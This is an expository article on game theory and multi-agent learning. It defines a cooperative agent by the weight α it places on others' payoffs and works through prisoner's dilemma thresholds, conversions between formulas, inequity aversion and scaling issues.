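# Defining Cooperative Agents by the Weight They Put on Others' Payoffs

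## What it means to define cooperation by concern for others' payoffs

An agent's objective can include only its own payoff, or it can also give some weight to the payoffs of others. Under one definition of a *cooperative agent*, the more weight it gives them, the more cooperative it is. Economists, biologists, social psychologists and researchers who train artificial agents have all used versions of this idea, under names such as sympathy, altruism, social preference and prosociality.

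The definition concerns what an agent is trying to achieve, not how well it behaves. A shopkeeper who gives honest change only to keep customers coming back behaves well but puts zero weight on their payoffs. Someone who cares a good deal about a neighbour but sees no way to help puts positive weight on the neighbour's payoff, even though their behaviour doesn't show it.

### Games, equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

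A *game*, in the technical sense, is any situation in which what each participant gets depends on the others' choices as well as its own. To specify one, a theorist lists the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff from every combination of actions. Payoffs can be money, points, offspring or the numerical reward a learning program receives. A player's *material payoff* is what it receives from the game itself, before counting any concern it has for others.

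A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) explain in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* that if learning agents each treat the others as a fixed part of the environment and the group settles on definite strategies, those strategies form a Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium may be poor. Its quality is usually measured by *joint welfare*, the sum of all players' material payoffs.

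In the *prisoner's dilemma*, the equilibrium does not maximize the players' joint welfare. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The two examples below list the row player's payoff first in each cell.

| Game A | Column cooperates | Column defects |
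|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| Row defects | 10, 0 | 4, 4 |

| Game B | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| Row defects | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

In Game A, if the column player cooperates, the row player gets 10 by defecting and 8 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 4 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, and the column player reasons identically, so both defect and get 4 each. Their joint welfare is 8, whereas mutual cooperation would have made it 16. The same reasoning leads both players to defect in Game B, where joint welfare is 4 instead of 12.

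In Game A, a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 4 by defecting against a defector. In Game B, those gains are 4 and 2. A selfish player has no reason to treat the two games differently, but the difference matters once the players care about each other's payoffs.

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses *social dilemma* for the wider class of situations in which individual and collective rationality conflict. Theory predicts defection in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, yet people often cooperate. CORE Econ's textbook unit *Social preferences* offers altruism as one possible explanation.

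### Adding the weight

For two players the proposal takes one line:

u_i = π_i + απ_j

Here π_i is player i's own material payoff and π_j is the other player's. The *altruism weight* α is how much the player values one unit of the other's material payoff relative to one unit of its own. At α = 0 the player is selfish, at α = 1 it values both payoffs equally, and below zero it is spiteful and will give up some of its own material payoff to reduce the other's. The player maximises u_i, its *effective payoff*. Replacing every material payoff in a game with the effective one, while keeping the actions the same, produces the *transformed game*.

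Suppose both players in Game A have α = 0.5. If both cooperate, each has 8 plus half of the other's 8, or 12. If both defect, each has 4 plus half of the other's 4, or 6. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator has 0 plus half of 10, or 5, and the defector has 10 plus half of 0, or 10.

| Game A transformed, α = 0.5 | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 12, 12 | 5, 10 |
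| Row defects | 10, 5 | 6, 6 |

Cooperating is now better against a cooperator, 12 to 10, but defecting is still better against a defector, 6 to 5. The transformed game therefore has two equilibria in which each player picks a definite action. The weight has made mutual cooperation an equilibrium, and mutual defection remains one. What the players do depends on what they expect of each other. A player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability p compares 12p + 5(1 − p) from cooperating with 10p + 6(1 − p) from defecting, and cooperates if p is above one third.

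Game theorists call this pattern a *stag hunt*, after a story in which two hunters can bring down a stag together but a hunter who tries alone comes home with nothing. A weight of 0.5 turns Game A from a dilemma into a problem of trust. Altruism can also make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. In CORE Econ's example, two farmers choose between a toxic pesticide and a gentler method of pest control, with prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. A farmer who cares enough about the neighbour's income prefers the gentler method whichever one the neighbour uses. The weight needed depends on the payoffs.

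### Two sets of books

The transformed game is used to predict what players will do, but their welfare should be measured by their material payoffs. Suppose the two players in Game A start out selfish and defect. Each then acquires a weight of 0.5 but keeps defecting because they expect the other to defect. Their effective payoffs rise from 4 to 6, while each still has a material payoff of 4 and joint welfare is still 8. If effective payoffs counted as welfare, then in any game with positive payoffs every increase in α would be an improvement, even if nobody changed what they did.

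One can make a similar mistake about a single player. An agent with α = 0.5 that cooperates with a defector has an effective payoff of 5, which sounds tolerable, but its material payoff is 0.

The safe procedure is to find the equilibria using effective payoffs, then add up the material payoffs from the original table. Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, takes this approach, using the weight to determine the players' preferences and best responses and then tracking what happens to their "actual, material payoffs". The question is whether caring about others raises the players' material payoffs, so the totals should leave out the enjoyment of a friend's good fortune, even though that enjoyment may make a person better off.

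### Where the idea comes from

The formula is older than game theory. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick had divided the pursuit of happiness into egoism and utilitarianism. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth disagreed, arguing that there are indefinitely many "impure" methods between the two, in which another person's happiness "counts for a fraction" rather than for nothing or for one. An appendix adds that the fraction doubtless shrinks with the "social distance" between the agent and the other person.

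Edgeworth gives the algebra in a footnote about bargaining. He considers two parties, X and Y, who have no competitors to fix their terms and so could settle on any of a range of contracts. If X maximises its own utility plus λ times Y's, where λ is what Edgeworth called a coefficient of effective sympathy, and Y does the same with its own coefficient, the range narrows. As the coefficients grow, it shrinks towards the contract that gives the greatest total utility.

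Biologists reached the same expression through different reasoning. In W. D. Hamilton's theory of kin selection, as Milchtaich recounts, natural selection favours acts that maximise an animal's own fitness plus the fitness of each affected relative multiplied by that relative's relatedness to the animal. Relatedness is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.25 for half-siblings. The transformed table above therefore also describes two full siblings playing Game A with payoffs counted in offspring.

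In 1978 the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut distinguished two payoff tables. The environment and each person's needs and skills determine the *given matrix*. The *effective matrix* governs what people do after they have taken each other into account. *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples* (Borden, 1983) illustrates the step from the first to the second with a prisoner's dilemma played for money. Two partners sit in separate rooms, each with a black and a red button. If both press black, each wins $1; if both press red, each loses $1; if they differ, the one who pressed red wins $2 and the other loses $2. Partners who care about the couple's total, which corresponds to α = 1 in the formula, count $2 if both press black, −$2 if both press red, and $0 if they differ. Pressing black is then the better choice whatever the other does.

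Borden ran into trouble when using this framework to study real couples. Kelley had asked 96 students to rate common events with a partner, first supposing that the partner had no preference and then that the partner had a clear one. He treated the change in ratings as the step from given to effective payoffs. Borden objected that these are just two different given situations. People's own tastes also change through living with someone, so there may be no fixed set of selfish preferences for caring to transform. For a couple deciding who cleans the apartment, the material payoff may not exist as a separate quantity. This seems right about household chores, but the objection is much weaker when somebody has written the material payoffs down, as an experimenter does with money and a programmer does with reward.

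Economists then tried to estimate this weight. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, gives each player an altruism coefficient between −1 and 1, known only to that player, and assumes that the distribution of coefficients in the population is the same across different types of games. Levine tested the simplest version on the ultimatum game, in which one player demands a share of $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the other player rejects, neither gets anything. Levine inferred how spiteful responders must be from their rejections, but proposers drawn from the same population should then have demanded a good deal more than the real ones did. Because a fixed weight didn't fit both roles, Levine let each player's weight depend partly on how altruistic they believe their opponent to be.

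The most recent users are researchers in *reinforcement learning*, where a program adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained agents on a mixture of their own reward and their partner's, and called the partner's share of the mixture the agent's level of prosociality, with 0.5 meaning equal concern. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, explicitly adopted the psychological model. The reward from the environment corresponds to the given matrix, and adding a term for how the agent prefers rewards to be distributed between itself and the group produces the effective matrix. This term is not a simple multiple of the others' rewards, but the two-step structure is the same.

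### The appeal, and what could go wrong

The definition is attractive partly because a single number places agents on a line from spite through selfishness to equal concern. Milchtaich adds that the linear formula may approximate more complicated preferences when concern for others is weak, since α is then the ratio of the utility an agent gains from a small increase in the other's payoff to the utility it gains from an equal increase in its own.

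A weight on others' payoffs can also be applied to any game, because it requires only payoffs. "Choose the cooperative action" is an instruction only in games where somebody has labelled an action cooperative, and Levine makes a similar complaint about fairness, of which no obvious notion applies to all games. Whether a real person's weight stays the same from one game to the next is an empirical question, and Levine's evidence on it is encouraging. He estimated the distribution of weights from ultimatum games and from the last round of a game in which two players take turns to grab a growing pot or pass it on. That distribution then explained the earlier rounds of the pot game reasonably well, with no parameters left to adjust, and explained contributions to a public good more roughly. But these results are for the repaired model, in which the weight responds to the opponent, so they are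 not evidence that a person's α is constant.

Another advantage for artificial agents is that a designer can set the weight directly. The training reward is already a number, and adding a fraction of another agent's reward takes only a small change to the code. Peysakhovich and Lerer found that in stag hunts this can benefit even a designer who controls one agent and cares only about that agent's reward, because a prosocial agent makes it more likely that both players settle on the better equilibrium.

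The obvious test of whether the definition deserves the word "cooperative" is whether putting more weight on others' payoffs raises joint welfare. More weight does not always do so. Milchtaich shows that even in a symmetric game with a single symmetric equilibrium, two players can both end up materially worse off when they care mildly about each other than when they are selfish, and better off when they resent each other than in either case. This happens only when the equilibrium is unstable in a particular sense, so how serious the problem is depends on how often such equilibria occur.

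Du and colleagues want agents that cooperate with like-minded strangers and resist exploitation by others, but a fixed weight does not guarantee both. Suppose an altruist with α = 0.5 plays a selfish agent that always defects. In Game A, the altruist's best reply is also to defect, and each gets 4. In Game B, the altruist's effective payoff is 5 if it cooperates and 3 if it defects, so it cooperates, receiving 0 while its partner receives 10. Joint welfare is then 10, compared with 4 if both had defected, so this weight does well on the welfare test even though the altruist gets nothing.

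A designer who writes α into a training reward knows its value. For a person, or for a machine that somebody else built, an observer must infer α from choices, and different weights can produce the same choice. In Game A, a selfish player defects, but so does a player with α = 0.5 who expects the other player to defect. Cooperation is also ambiguous if the players will meet again. As Peysakhovich and Lerer note, repeated play can sustain mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma where a single round cannot, and the players need not care about each other.

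## Choosing the formula and the units

The formula π_i + απ_j is one of several in use, and the same number can mean different things in different formulas. For example, a prosociality of 0.5 in Peysakhovich and Lerer's agents means equal concern for both players, whereas α = 0.5 gives the other player's payoff half the weight of the agent's own. Anyone comparing results has to convert the weights to a common formula and then check what the payoffs measure.

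### Converting to α

Peysakhovich and Lerer's mixture has the form (1 − w)π_i + wπ_j. Multiplying a player's effective payoff by a positive number doesn't change which option the player prefers, so we can divide by 1 − w to get π_i + [w/(1 − w)]π_j. The altruism weight is therefore w/(1 − w).

Psychologists use questionnaires to measure *social value orientation* (SVO), an angle that can be converted to α in the same way. An agent with angle θ maximises cos θ × π_i + sin θ × π_j. Dividing by cos θ gives π_i + tan θ × π_j, so α = tan θ. An angle of 0° means selfishness, 45° means equal concern and a negative angle means spite.

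Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add β times the total welfare to each player's own payoff. The total includes the player's own payoff, so that payoff has weight 1 + β and the other player's has weight β. This makes α = β/(1 + β), which stays below 1 however large β becomes. In one of their prisoner's dilemmas, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium only when β reaches 1, which is easy to misread as equal concern for both players but corresponds to α = 0.5.

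In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du et al., 2025), each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Each agent therefore receives s of its own reward and (1 − s)/(n − 1) of each other agent's, so α is (1 − s)/((n − 1)s).

The table gives the setting in each formula that produces α = 0.5. "Total" includes the agent's own payoff.

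| Effective payoff | α | Setting for α = 0.5, two players | Setting for α = 0.5, seven players |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 − w) × own + w × sum of others' | w/(1 − w) | w = 0.33 | w = 0.33 |
| cos θ × own + sin θ × sum of others' | tan θ | θ = 26.6° | θ = 26.6° |
| own + β × total | β/(1 + β) | β = 1 | β = 1 |
| s × own + (1 − s) × mean of others' | (1 − s)/((n − 1)s) | s = 0.67 | s = 0.25 |
| own + m × mean of others' | m/(n − 1) | m = 0.5 | m = 3 |

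In Game A with β = 1, a player's effective payoff is 24 from mutual cooperation, 20 from defecting on a cooperator, 10 from cooperating with a defector and 12 from mutual defection. Each payoff is twice what it was with α = 0.5, so the players have the same incentives.

The retained share needs particular care because its meaning depends heavily on group size. An agent that keeps 29% of its reward puts a weight of only about 0.4 on each of the others in the seven-player games that Willis and colleagues study, but would put a weight of about 2.4 on the other player in a two-player game.

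Reward exchange also differs from altruism in how much each player ends up with. Suppose both players in Game B have agreed to keep two thirds of their rewards, and one cooperates while the other defects. The defector keeps 6.67 of its 10, and the cooperator gets the other 3.33. Two altruists with α = 0.5 have the same incentives, but the cooperator gets 0.

Formulas that look alike can differ in one term. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) adds an SVO term to the agent's own reward instead of replacing that reward. In one of its training methods, the agent's own score has a coefficient of 1 + c cos θ and the others' average score has a coefficient of c sin θ, where c is the strength of the social term and θ is the SVO angle. With c = 1 and θ = 45°, the ratio of the others' coefficient to the agent's own is 0.41. It would be 1 if the SVO term replaced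 the reward.

### Caring about many others

With more than two players, α can multiply either the sum or the mean of the others' payoffs. Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of payoff to raise one other player's payoff by 3. If α is 0.5 and multiplies the sum, that gain is worth 1.5 to the agent, so it helps in a group of any size. If α is 0.5 and multiplies the mean, the agent helps in a group of two but not in a group of seven, where the recipient's payoff has a weight of one twelfth and the gain is worth only 0.25 to the agent.

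Weighting the mean of others' payoffs keeps an agent's total concern for them fixed as the group grows, while weighting the sum keeps its concern for each person fixed. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, divide their social terms by n − 1 so that the terms' relative importance doesn't depend on the number of players. Mohamed and colleagues also use means. This is a reasonable way to stop a social term from swamping an agent's own reward in a large group, but an agent that gives equal weight to its own reward and the mean reward of six others counts each of them one sixth as much as itself. To maximise joint welfare, it would have to put a weight of 6 on the mean. The sum seems better for defining a cooperative agent, because α = 1 then means the same thing in every group, and adding bystanders whom an action doesn't affect doesn't change the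 agent's choice.

The weights need not be equal. In the general form, player i maximises π_i plus the sum of α_ij π_j over every other player j, and the weights form a table with one row per player. Hamilton's relatedness and Edgeworth's fraction are both special cases of α_ij. The table need not be symmetric, because a parent can care more about a child than the child cares about the parent.

In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) produce such a table through contracts in which each agent may promise different shares of its future reward to different agents. If Ann promises Bob 20% of her reward and Bob promises nothing, Bob has a weight of 0.2 on Ann's reward, while Ann's weight on Bob's is still zero. The agent who gives away reward is the one who gets cared about, which is the reverse of altruism as usually understood. The shares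 Ann promises can't add up to more than 100% of her reward, but there is no arithmetical limit on how many agents can care about her.

### Payoffs or utilities

So far α has multiplied the other player's material payoff. Jamison (2011), in *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, argues that this is inconsistent if an altruist is pleased by the other person's happiness. That happiness includes any pleasure the other person takes in other people's good fortune, so the altruist should count the other person's whole utility. Jamison makes an exception for firms, which probably care about one another's profits but not one another's feelings.

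Let V_i be player i's utility in this fuller sense, and let all n players have the same weight:

V_i = π_i + α × (sum of the others' V)

To find how much weight this puts on material payoffs, write V for the sum of all the utilities and Π for the sum of all the material payoffs. The others' utilities add up to V − V_i, so

(1 + α)V_i = π_i + αV

Adding these equations for all n players gives (1 + α)V = Π + nαV, and therefore V = Π/(1 − (n − 1)α). Putting that back into the equation for one player gives

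(1 + α)V_i = π_i + [α/(1 − (n − 1)α)]Π

Player i's own material payoff appears once by itself and once inside Π. Another player's appears only inside Π. The ratio of the two coefficients is the effective weight:

α/(1 − (n − 2)α)

With two players this weight is α, so the choice between payoffs and utilities makes no difference to behaviour. With three players and α = 0.3, it is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The extra concern comes through third parties. Ann is pleased when Bob does well, and she is also pleased that Carol is pleased for Bob.

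The derivation works only if (n − 1)α is below 1, because each round of sympathy changes utility by (n − 1)α times the previous round's change. If that factor is 1 or more, the changes never shrink. In a group of eleven, α must be below 0.1. As α approaches its limit, the effective weight approaches 1, so mutual concern for utilities can get arbitrarily close to equal concern for payoffs but cannot reach it.

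*Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) contains examples of what goes wrong at or past the limit. If each of two people has a utility of 1 plus the other's utility, no pair of numbers satisfies both equations. If the weight is 2, a solution exists but is absurd. Each person's utility equals minus one third of the sum of their own payoff and twice the other's, so two people who like their payoffs and each other are both better off when their payoffs fall. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) shows that well-behaved systems of this kind can be analysed as *dominant-diagonal* matrices. With equal weights, the diagonal is dominant if a person's coefficient of 1 on their own utility exceeds the sum of their weights on everyone else's, which is again (n − 1)α < 1.

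Jamison reports that, surprisingly, cooperating with an egoist takes less altruism than cooperating with another altruist. Defection hurts the egoist more, since an altruist gets some benefit from the defector's gain. But this result depends on the choice of formula. Jamison's altruist puts a weight of ½ on its own payoff and ½ on the other player's utility, so a unit of material payoff directly adds only half as much to an altruist's utility as to an egoist's. As a result, the altruist's effective weight on the other player's payoff, relative to its own, is 1 if the other player is an egoist and 0.5 if the other player is an altruist. If every player counted its own payoff in full, as in the formula above, the partner's altruism would make no difference in a two-player game.

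Weighting utilities may well describe human psychology better, but weighting material payoffs has clear advantages for defining a cooperative agent. The formula gives an answer for any α, the designer doesn't need to know the other players' sympathies, and the weighted payoffs are the same ones that make up joint welfare.

### What a unit is worth

The weight α is an exchange rate between one player's payoff and another's, so it depends on the units. Suppose someone records the column player's payoffs in Game A in half-dollars and leaves the row player's in dollars. The column player's numbers all double, so a row player with α = 0.5 has to switch to α = 0.25 to behave as before. When both payoffs were in dollars, this row player valued cooperating against a defector at 5 and defecting at 6, so it defected. If it keeps α = 0.5 after the change, it values cooperating at 0 + 0.5 × 20 = 10 and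 defecting at 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8, so it cooperates.

Apt and Schäfer prove that multiplying everybody's payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to them, doesn't change the required weight. So it doesn't matter whether an experimenter pays in dollars or cents. Jamison shows that the constant can even differ between players, because a constant doesn't affect the difference between two options. Only a change in the relative scale of the players' payoffs can change the required weight.

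The standard theory of utility permits exactly this change. A utility function in that theory summarises a person's choices among gambles. The theorist sets the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, then values anything in between by asking what chance of the best outcome the person would accept in exchange for it. Setting the best outcome at 100 would describe the same choices equally well. If the payoffs in a game are utilities of this kind, "Ann's α towards Bob is 0.5" means nothing until someone specifies how to convert between Ann's scale and Bob's.

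*On pure altruism* (Dziewulski and Woźny, 2026) gives an example in which an agent chooses between options 0 and 1. The agent gets a utility of 1 from option 1 and nothing from option 0, and adds the other person's utility to its own. The other person prefers option 0. If option 1 lowers their utility by ½, the agent's total is ½ and it picks option 1. If option 1 lowers their utility by 2, the total is −1 and the agent picks option 0. Both numbers represent the same preference, so the agent's choice depends on the analyst's arbitrary choice of scale.

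The easiest solution is to weight payoffs measured in a natural common unit, such as money or offspring. This gives α a definite meaning, though a dollar may matter far more to one player than to another. Rewards for artificial agents don't necessarily share a common unit, even if they appear to. If one team gives its agent 1 for each apple and another team gives its agent 100, equal weights on the two rewards make each of the second agent's apples count 100 times as much as each of the first's.

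Another option is to rescale each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1, or to have the same spread. Mohamed and colleagues do something like the second in one of their methods. They standardise the agents' scores before combining them, so the weight trades off standard deviations of one agent's score against standard deviations of another's. Any such rule involves a judgement about whose interests matter. Rescaling to the range 0 to 1 treats the gap between best and worst as equally important for every player, including one who hardly cares about the outcome. With this rescaling, adding a terrible option that nobody will take can also change an agent's choices, because it stretches one player's scale.

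A third approach is to measure the other player's outcome on one's own scale. In Mohamed and colleagues' paper, an agent may be able to see what others do without seeing their rewards, so each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what happened next. It then applies that model to another agent's experience to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. If all agents have the same reward function and the model is accurate, this estimate matches the other's reward. If their reward functions differ, the two outcomes are still measured in the same units, but the agent is promoting its own idea of what is good for the other. For example, an agent that values apples will leave some for an agent that gets no reward from them.

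### When concern depends on who is ahead

Not every social motive amounts to a constant α. Someone might ask what would happen if everybody acted as they do, or care more about partners who are kind. The best-known alternative in economics is *inequity aversion*, which Fehr and Schmidt proposed to explain why the same people give money away in some experiments and destroy it in others. With two players the formula is

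U_i = π_i − e × max(π_j − π_i, 0) − g × max(π_i − π_j, 0)

Here e (Fehr and Schmidt's α) is how much player i dislikes being behind, and g (their β) is how much it dislikes being ahead. With more than two players, each term becomes an average over the other players. Each player compares itself with every other player but doesn't mind inequality among the rest. Fehr and Schmidt assume that e is at least as large as g, and that g is at least 0 and below 1. A player with g = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At g = 1 the player would be willing to throw a dollar away just to reduce its lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. They put no upper limit on e. A player with e = 4 who is behind will give up a dollar if that costs the other player at least $1.25.

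Rearranging the formula gives a player who is ahead an altruism weight of g/(1 − g), which is zero or positive. A player who is behind has a weight of −e/(1 + e), which is zero or negative. So an inequity-averse player is altruistic towards those who have less and spiteful towards those who have more.

The two theories disagree about a choice between 400 for each player and 400 for oneself with 750 for the other. Anyone with a positive α takes the second option, since it gives the other player more without reducing their own payoff, while anyone with a positive e takes the first. In their survey *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2024) report that 69% of participants in an experiment by Charness and Rabin chose the unequal option. A selfish person would be indifferent and could have chosen it too. But half the participants also preferred 375 for themselves and 750 for the other to 400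 each, which a selfish person would not. With a constant weight, that choice requires an α of at least 25/350, or about 0.07.

These participants were students, however, and Fehr and Charness give reasons to doubt that they were typical. Studies that sort people by their choices between equal and unequal payments classify 7% to 12% of students as inequality averse, but 23% to 68% of people in broader samples. In Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis of 41 articles, the average estimates convert to an α of about 0.48 for people who are ahead and −0.35 for people who are behind. If that is right, a single α describes many people poorly, even if it is a good specification for a machine.

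In a prisoner's dilemma such as Game B, an altruist with α = 0.5 can differ sharply from an inequity-averse player with e = g = 0.5.

| Effective payoff in Game B | Altruist cooperates | Altruist defects | Inequity-averse player cooperates | Inequity-averse player defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other cooperates | 9 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Other defects | 5 | 3 | −5 | 2 |

The inequity-averse player matches what the other player does. The altruist defects against a cooperator and cooperates with a defector, because in Game B cooperating adds more to the other player's payoff when that player defects (8) than when they cooperate (6). Cooperating with a defector also lowers the altruist's own payoff less than cooperating with a cooperator does.

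Both formulas are made of straight lines, so they fit poorly when one person decides alone how to divide a sum of money with another. A person with any α below 1 keeps all of it. An inequity-averse person keeps all of it if g is below 0.5 and gives away half if g is above 0.5. Real people in such experiments give about 20% on average, and many give something between nothing and half. Jamison gets an intermediate gift from a curved formula. If the divider's utility is half their own payoff plus half the square root of the product of the two payoffs, they keep $8.54 out of $10. But this formula has no single α, because the divider's concern for the other person depends on how much each of them has.

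### Comparing altruists without a formula

Given all these ways to write down concern for others, it would help to have a definition of "more altruistic" that didn't depend on any of them. Dziewulski and Woźny provide one for a situation in which one person, the parent, makes a choice that affects both themselves and another, the descendant. They describe a parent by a rule that takes in the descendant's preferences and returns the preferences the parent acts on. One parent is more altruistic than another if, whatever the descendant's preferences and whatever the options, the descendant likes the first parent's choice at least as much as the second's. (When a parent is indifferent between several options, the definition compares the sets of options they might choose.)

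They prove that this is equivalent to requiring that whenever the descendant strictly prefers option x to option y and the less altruistic parent also prefers x, the more altruistic parent prefers x too. This condition uses only rankings, so it avoids the problem of units.

It also largely supports using α as a measure of altruism. Suppose two agents have the same material payoffs and measure the other player's payoff on the same scale, but one has a higher α. If the other player prefers x to y, raising α can only increase the agent's preference for x over y. The agent with the higher α is therefore more altruistic in this sense. Dziewulski and Woźny give a version in which the scale comes from rankings. The parent adds the option's place in their own ranking to α times its place in the descendant's ranking.

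Without the shared payoffs, the comparison can fail. Two parents who ignore the descendant but have different tastes are not ranked, because some descendants would prefer the first parent's choices and others the second's. The comparison can also fail with positive weights. Someone with α = 0.5 who loves camping may choose worse holidays for a companion who hates tents than someone with α = 0.2 who likes hotels. The ordering also extends past equal concern to the most altruistic parent, who adopts the descendant's preferences, which corresponds to w = 1 in the mixture formula.

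Dziewulski and Woźny define when someone is altruistic, rather than just more altruistic than someone else, by comparing them with a person who has the same *core preferences* but never takes the descendant into account. Core preferences are the ones a person follows when the descendant is indifferent. By this definition, altruists are exactly the people who obey the *Pareto principle*: if one option is at least as good as another by both their core preferences and the descendant's, they don't prefer the other. If the core preference is for more money for oneself, inequity aversion violates this principle. Someone who chooses 400 each over 400 for themselves and 750 for the other person gains nothing and leaves the other person with 350 less.

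Even a larger gift doesn't always come from a more altruistic giver. Dziewulski and Woźny note that a spiteful person might give more than a kind one if the recipient would feel very guilty about having more than the giver. They think such recipients are rare, and for ordinary ones more altruism does mean larger gifts. But all of this concerns one person choosing for two. When both players choose, a change in one player's weight can alter what the other does, and a player who is more altruistic in every choice may still end up in an equilibrium the other likes less.

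## Computing how much weight a dilemma needs

How much weight a player needs in order to cooperate depends on what the other player does, so a prisoner's dilemma has two thresholds.

Suppose the other player cooperates. A player who also cooperates gets R, as does the other player, so its effective payoff is R + αR. If it defects, it gets T and the other player gets S, so its effective payoff is T + αS. Cooperating is at least as good if R + αR ≥ T + αS, which rearranges to

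α ≥ (T − R)/(R − S)

If the other player defects, cooperating is worth S + αT and defecting is worth P + αP. Cooperating is then at least as good if

α ≥ (P − S)/(T − P)

Let α_C be the threshold against a cooperator and α_D the threshold against a defector. Each is what the player gives up by cooperating, divided by what the other player gains from it. In Game A, a player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 and the other player gains 8, so α_C is 1/4. A player who cooperates with a defector gives up 4 and the other player gains 6, so α_D is 2/3. In Game B, α_C is 2/3 and α_D is 1/4.

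Whether α_C is lower than α_D depends on a simple comparison of sums. Write x for T − R, y for P − S and d for R − P, all of which are positive in a prisoner's dilemma. Then R − S equals d + y and T − P equals d + x, so α_C is x/(d + y) and α_D is y/(d + x). Cross-multiplying, α_C is lower exactly when x(d + x) < y(d + y). Since z(d + z) increases with z for positive z, this is true exactly when x < y. That means T − R < P − S, or

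R + P > T + S

In Game A, R + P is 12 and T + S is 10. In Game B, R + P is only 8.

The thresholds can exceed 1. A player with α = 1 maximises joint welfare, so α_D is above 1 whenever a switch from mutual defection to cooperation by one player would lower the total. With T = 10, R = 9, P = 6 and S = 0, α_D is 1.5. Two players who care about each other as much as themselves can remain in mutual defection there, because joint welfare would fall from 12 to 10 if only one of them cooperated. α_C is above 1 if T + S exceeds 2R, but then mutual cooperation isn't the best outcome for the pair.

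These formulas apply when the weight multiplies the payoffs themselves. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) uses the logarithms of payoffs instead, so that proportional changes matter, and the threshold against a cooperator becomes (log T − log R)/(log R − log S). This version requires positive payoffs and a meaningful zero, because adding the same amount to every payoff changes the threshold. In Game A, the logarithmic threshold would be 0.09 if 1 were added to every payoff and 0.18 if 10 were added, while the ordinary α_C would be 1/4 in both cases.

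### Stag hunt, chicken and harmony

As α rises, each game passes through three ranges. The table lists the equilibria in which both players choose a definite action.

| α | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Prisoner's dilemma: both defect | Prisoner's dilemma: both defect |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | Stag hunt: both cooperate, or both defect | Chicken: one cooperates and the other defects |
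| Above 2/3 | Harmony: both cooperate | Harmony: both cooperate |

In the middle range of Game A, α is high enough to make cooperating the best reply to a cooperator but not to a defector, so each player wants to match the other. In the middle range of Game B, cooperating is the best reply to a defector but not to a cooperator, so each player wants to do the opposite of the other. Game theorists call this *chicken*, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. They call a game *harmony* when cooperating is best whatever the other player does.

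Although α_C for Game A is 1/4, a weight of 1/4 does not solve the dilemma, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium up to 2/3. Between these two weights, the trust a player needs in order to cooperate falls as α rises. A player gains 8α − 2 by cooperating with a cooperator and loses 4 − 6α by cooperating with a defector, so it cooperates if it thinks the other player will do so with probability above (2 − 3α)/(1 + α). This threshold is 85% at α = 0.3, 33% at 0.5, and 12.5% at 0.6, so a weight just above 1/4 is of little use to players who have any real doubt about each other.

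Game B has a different problem in the middle range, where one player has to cooperate but nothing in the game determines which one. Both players can also randomise in equilibrium, each cooperating with probability (4α − 1)/(1 + α), which is two thirds at α = 0.5. If the players' weights differ, the α in this formula is the other player's, because each player must randomise in a way that leaves the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) derives the same two thresholds and finds that a player's probability of cooperating rises from 0 to 1 as its opponent's weight goes from α_D to α_C. So in this equilibrium, when a player becomes more altruistic, its opponent cooperates more often and its own probability of cooperating stays the same.

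### The donation game and Hamilton's rule

The middle range disappears if the cost and benefit of cooperating don't depend on what the other player does. In the *donation game*, each player can give the other a benefit b at a cost c to itself, where b > c. The payoffs are T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Both formulas then give c/b, so a player helps if αb ≥ c, whatever it expects the other to do. With relatedness in place of α, this is *Hamilton's rule* for when natural selection favours helping a relative.

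A prisoner's dilemma has this structure exactly when R + P = T + S. For example, with T = 10, R = 7, P = 3 and S = 0, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 3 and raises the other player's by 7. The threshold is 3/7, or about 0.43, so full siblings would cooperate and half-siblings would not. *On the suitability of the 2 x 2 games for studying reciprocal cooperation and kin selection* proves that the prisoner's dilemma is the only symmetric two-player, two-action game that can represent a donation game in which helping leaves the helper worse off. But not every prisoner's dilemma is a donation game. In Game A, siblings' relatedness of 0.5 falls between the two thresholds, so comparing it with a single cost-to-benefit ratio would not settle what they do.

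### The selfishness level

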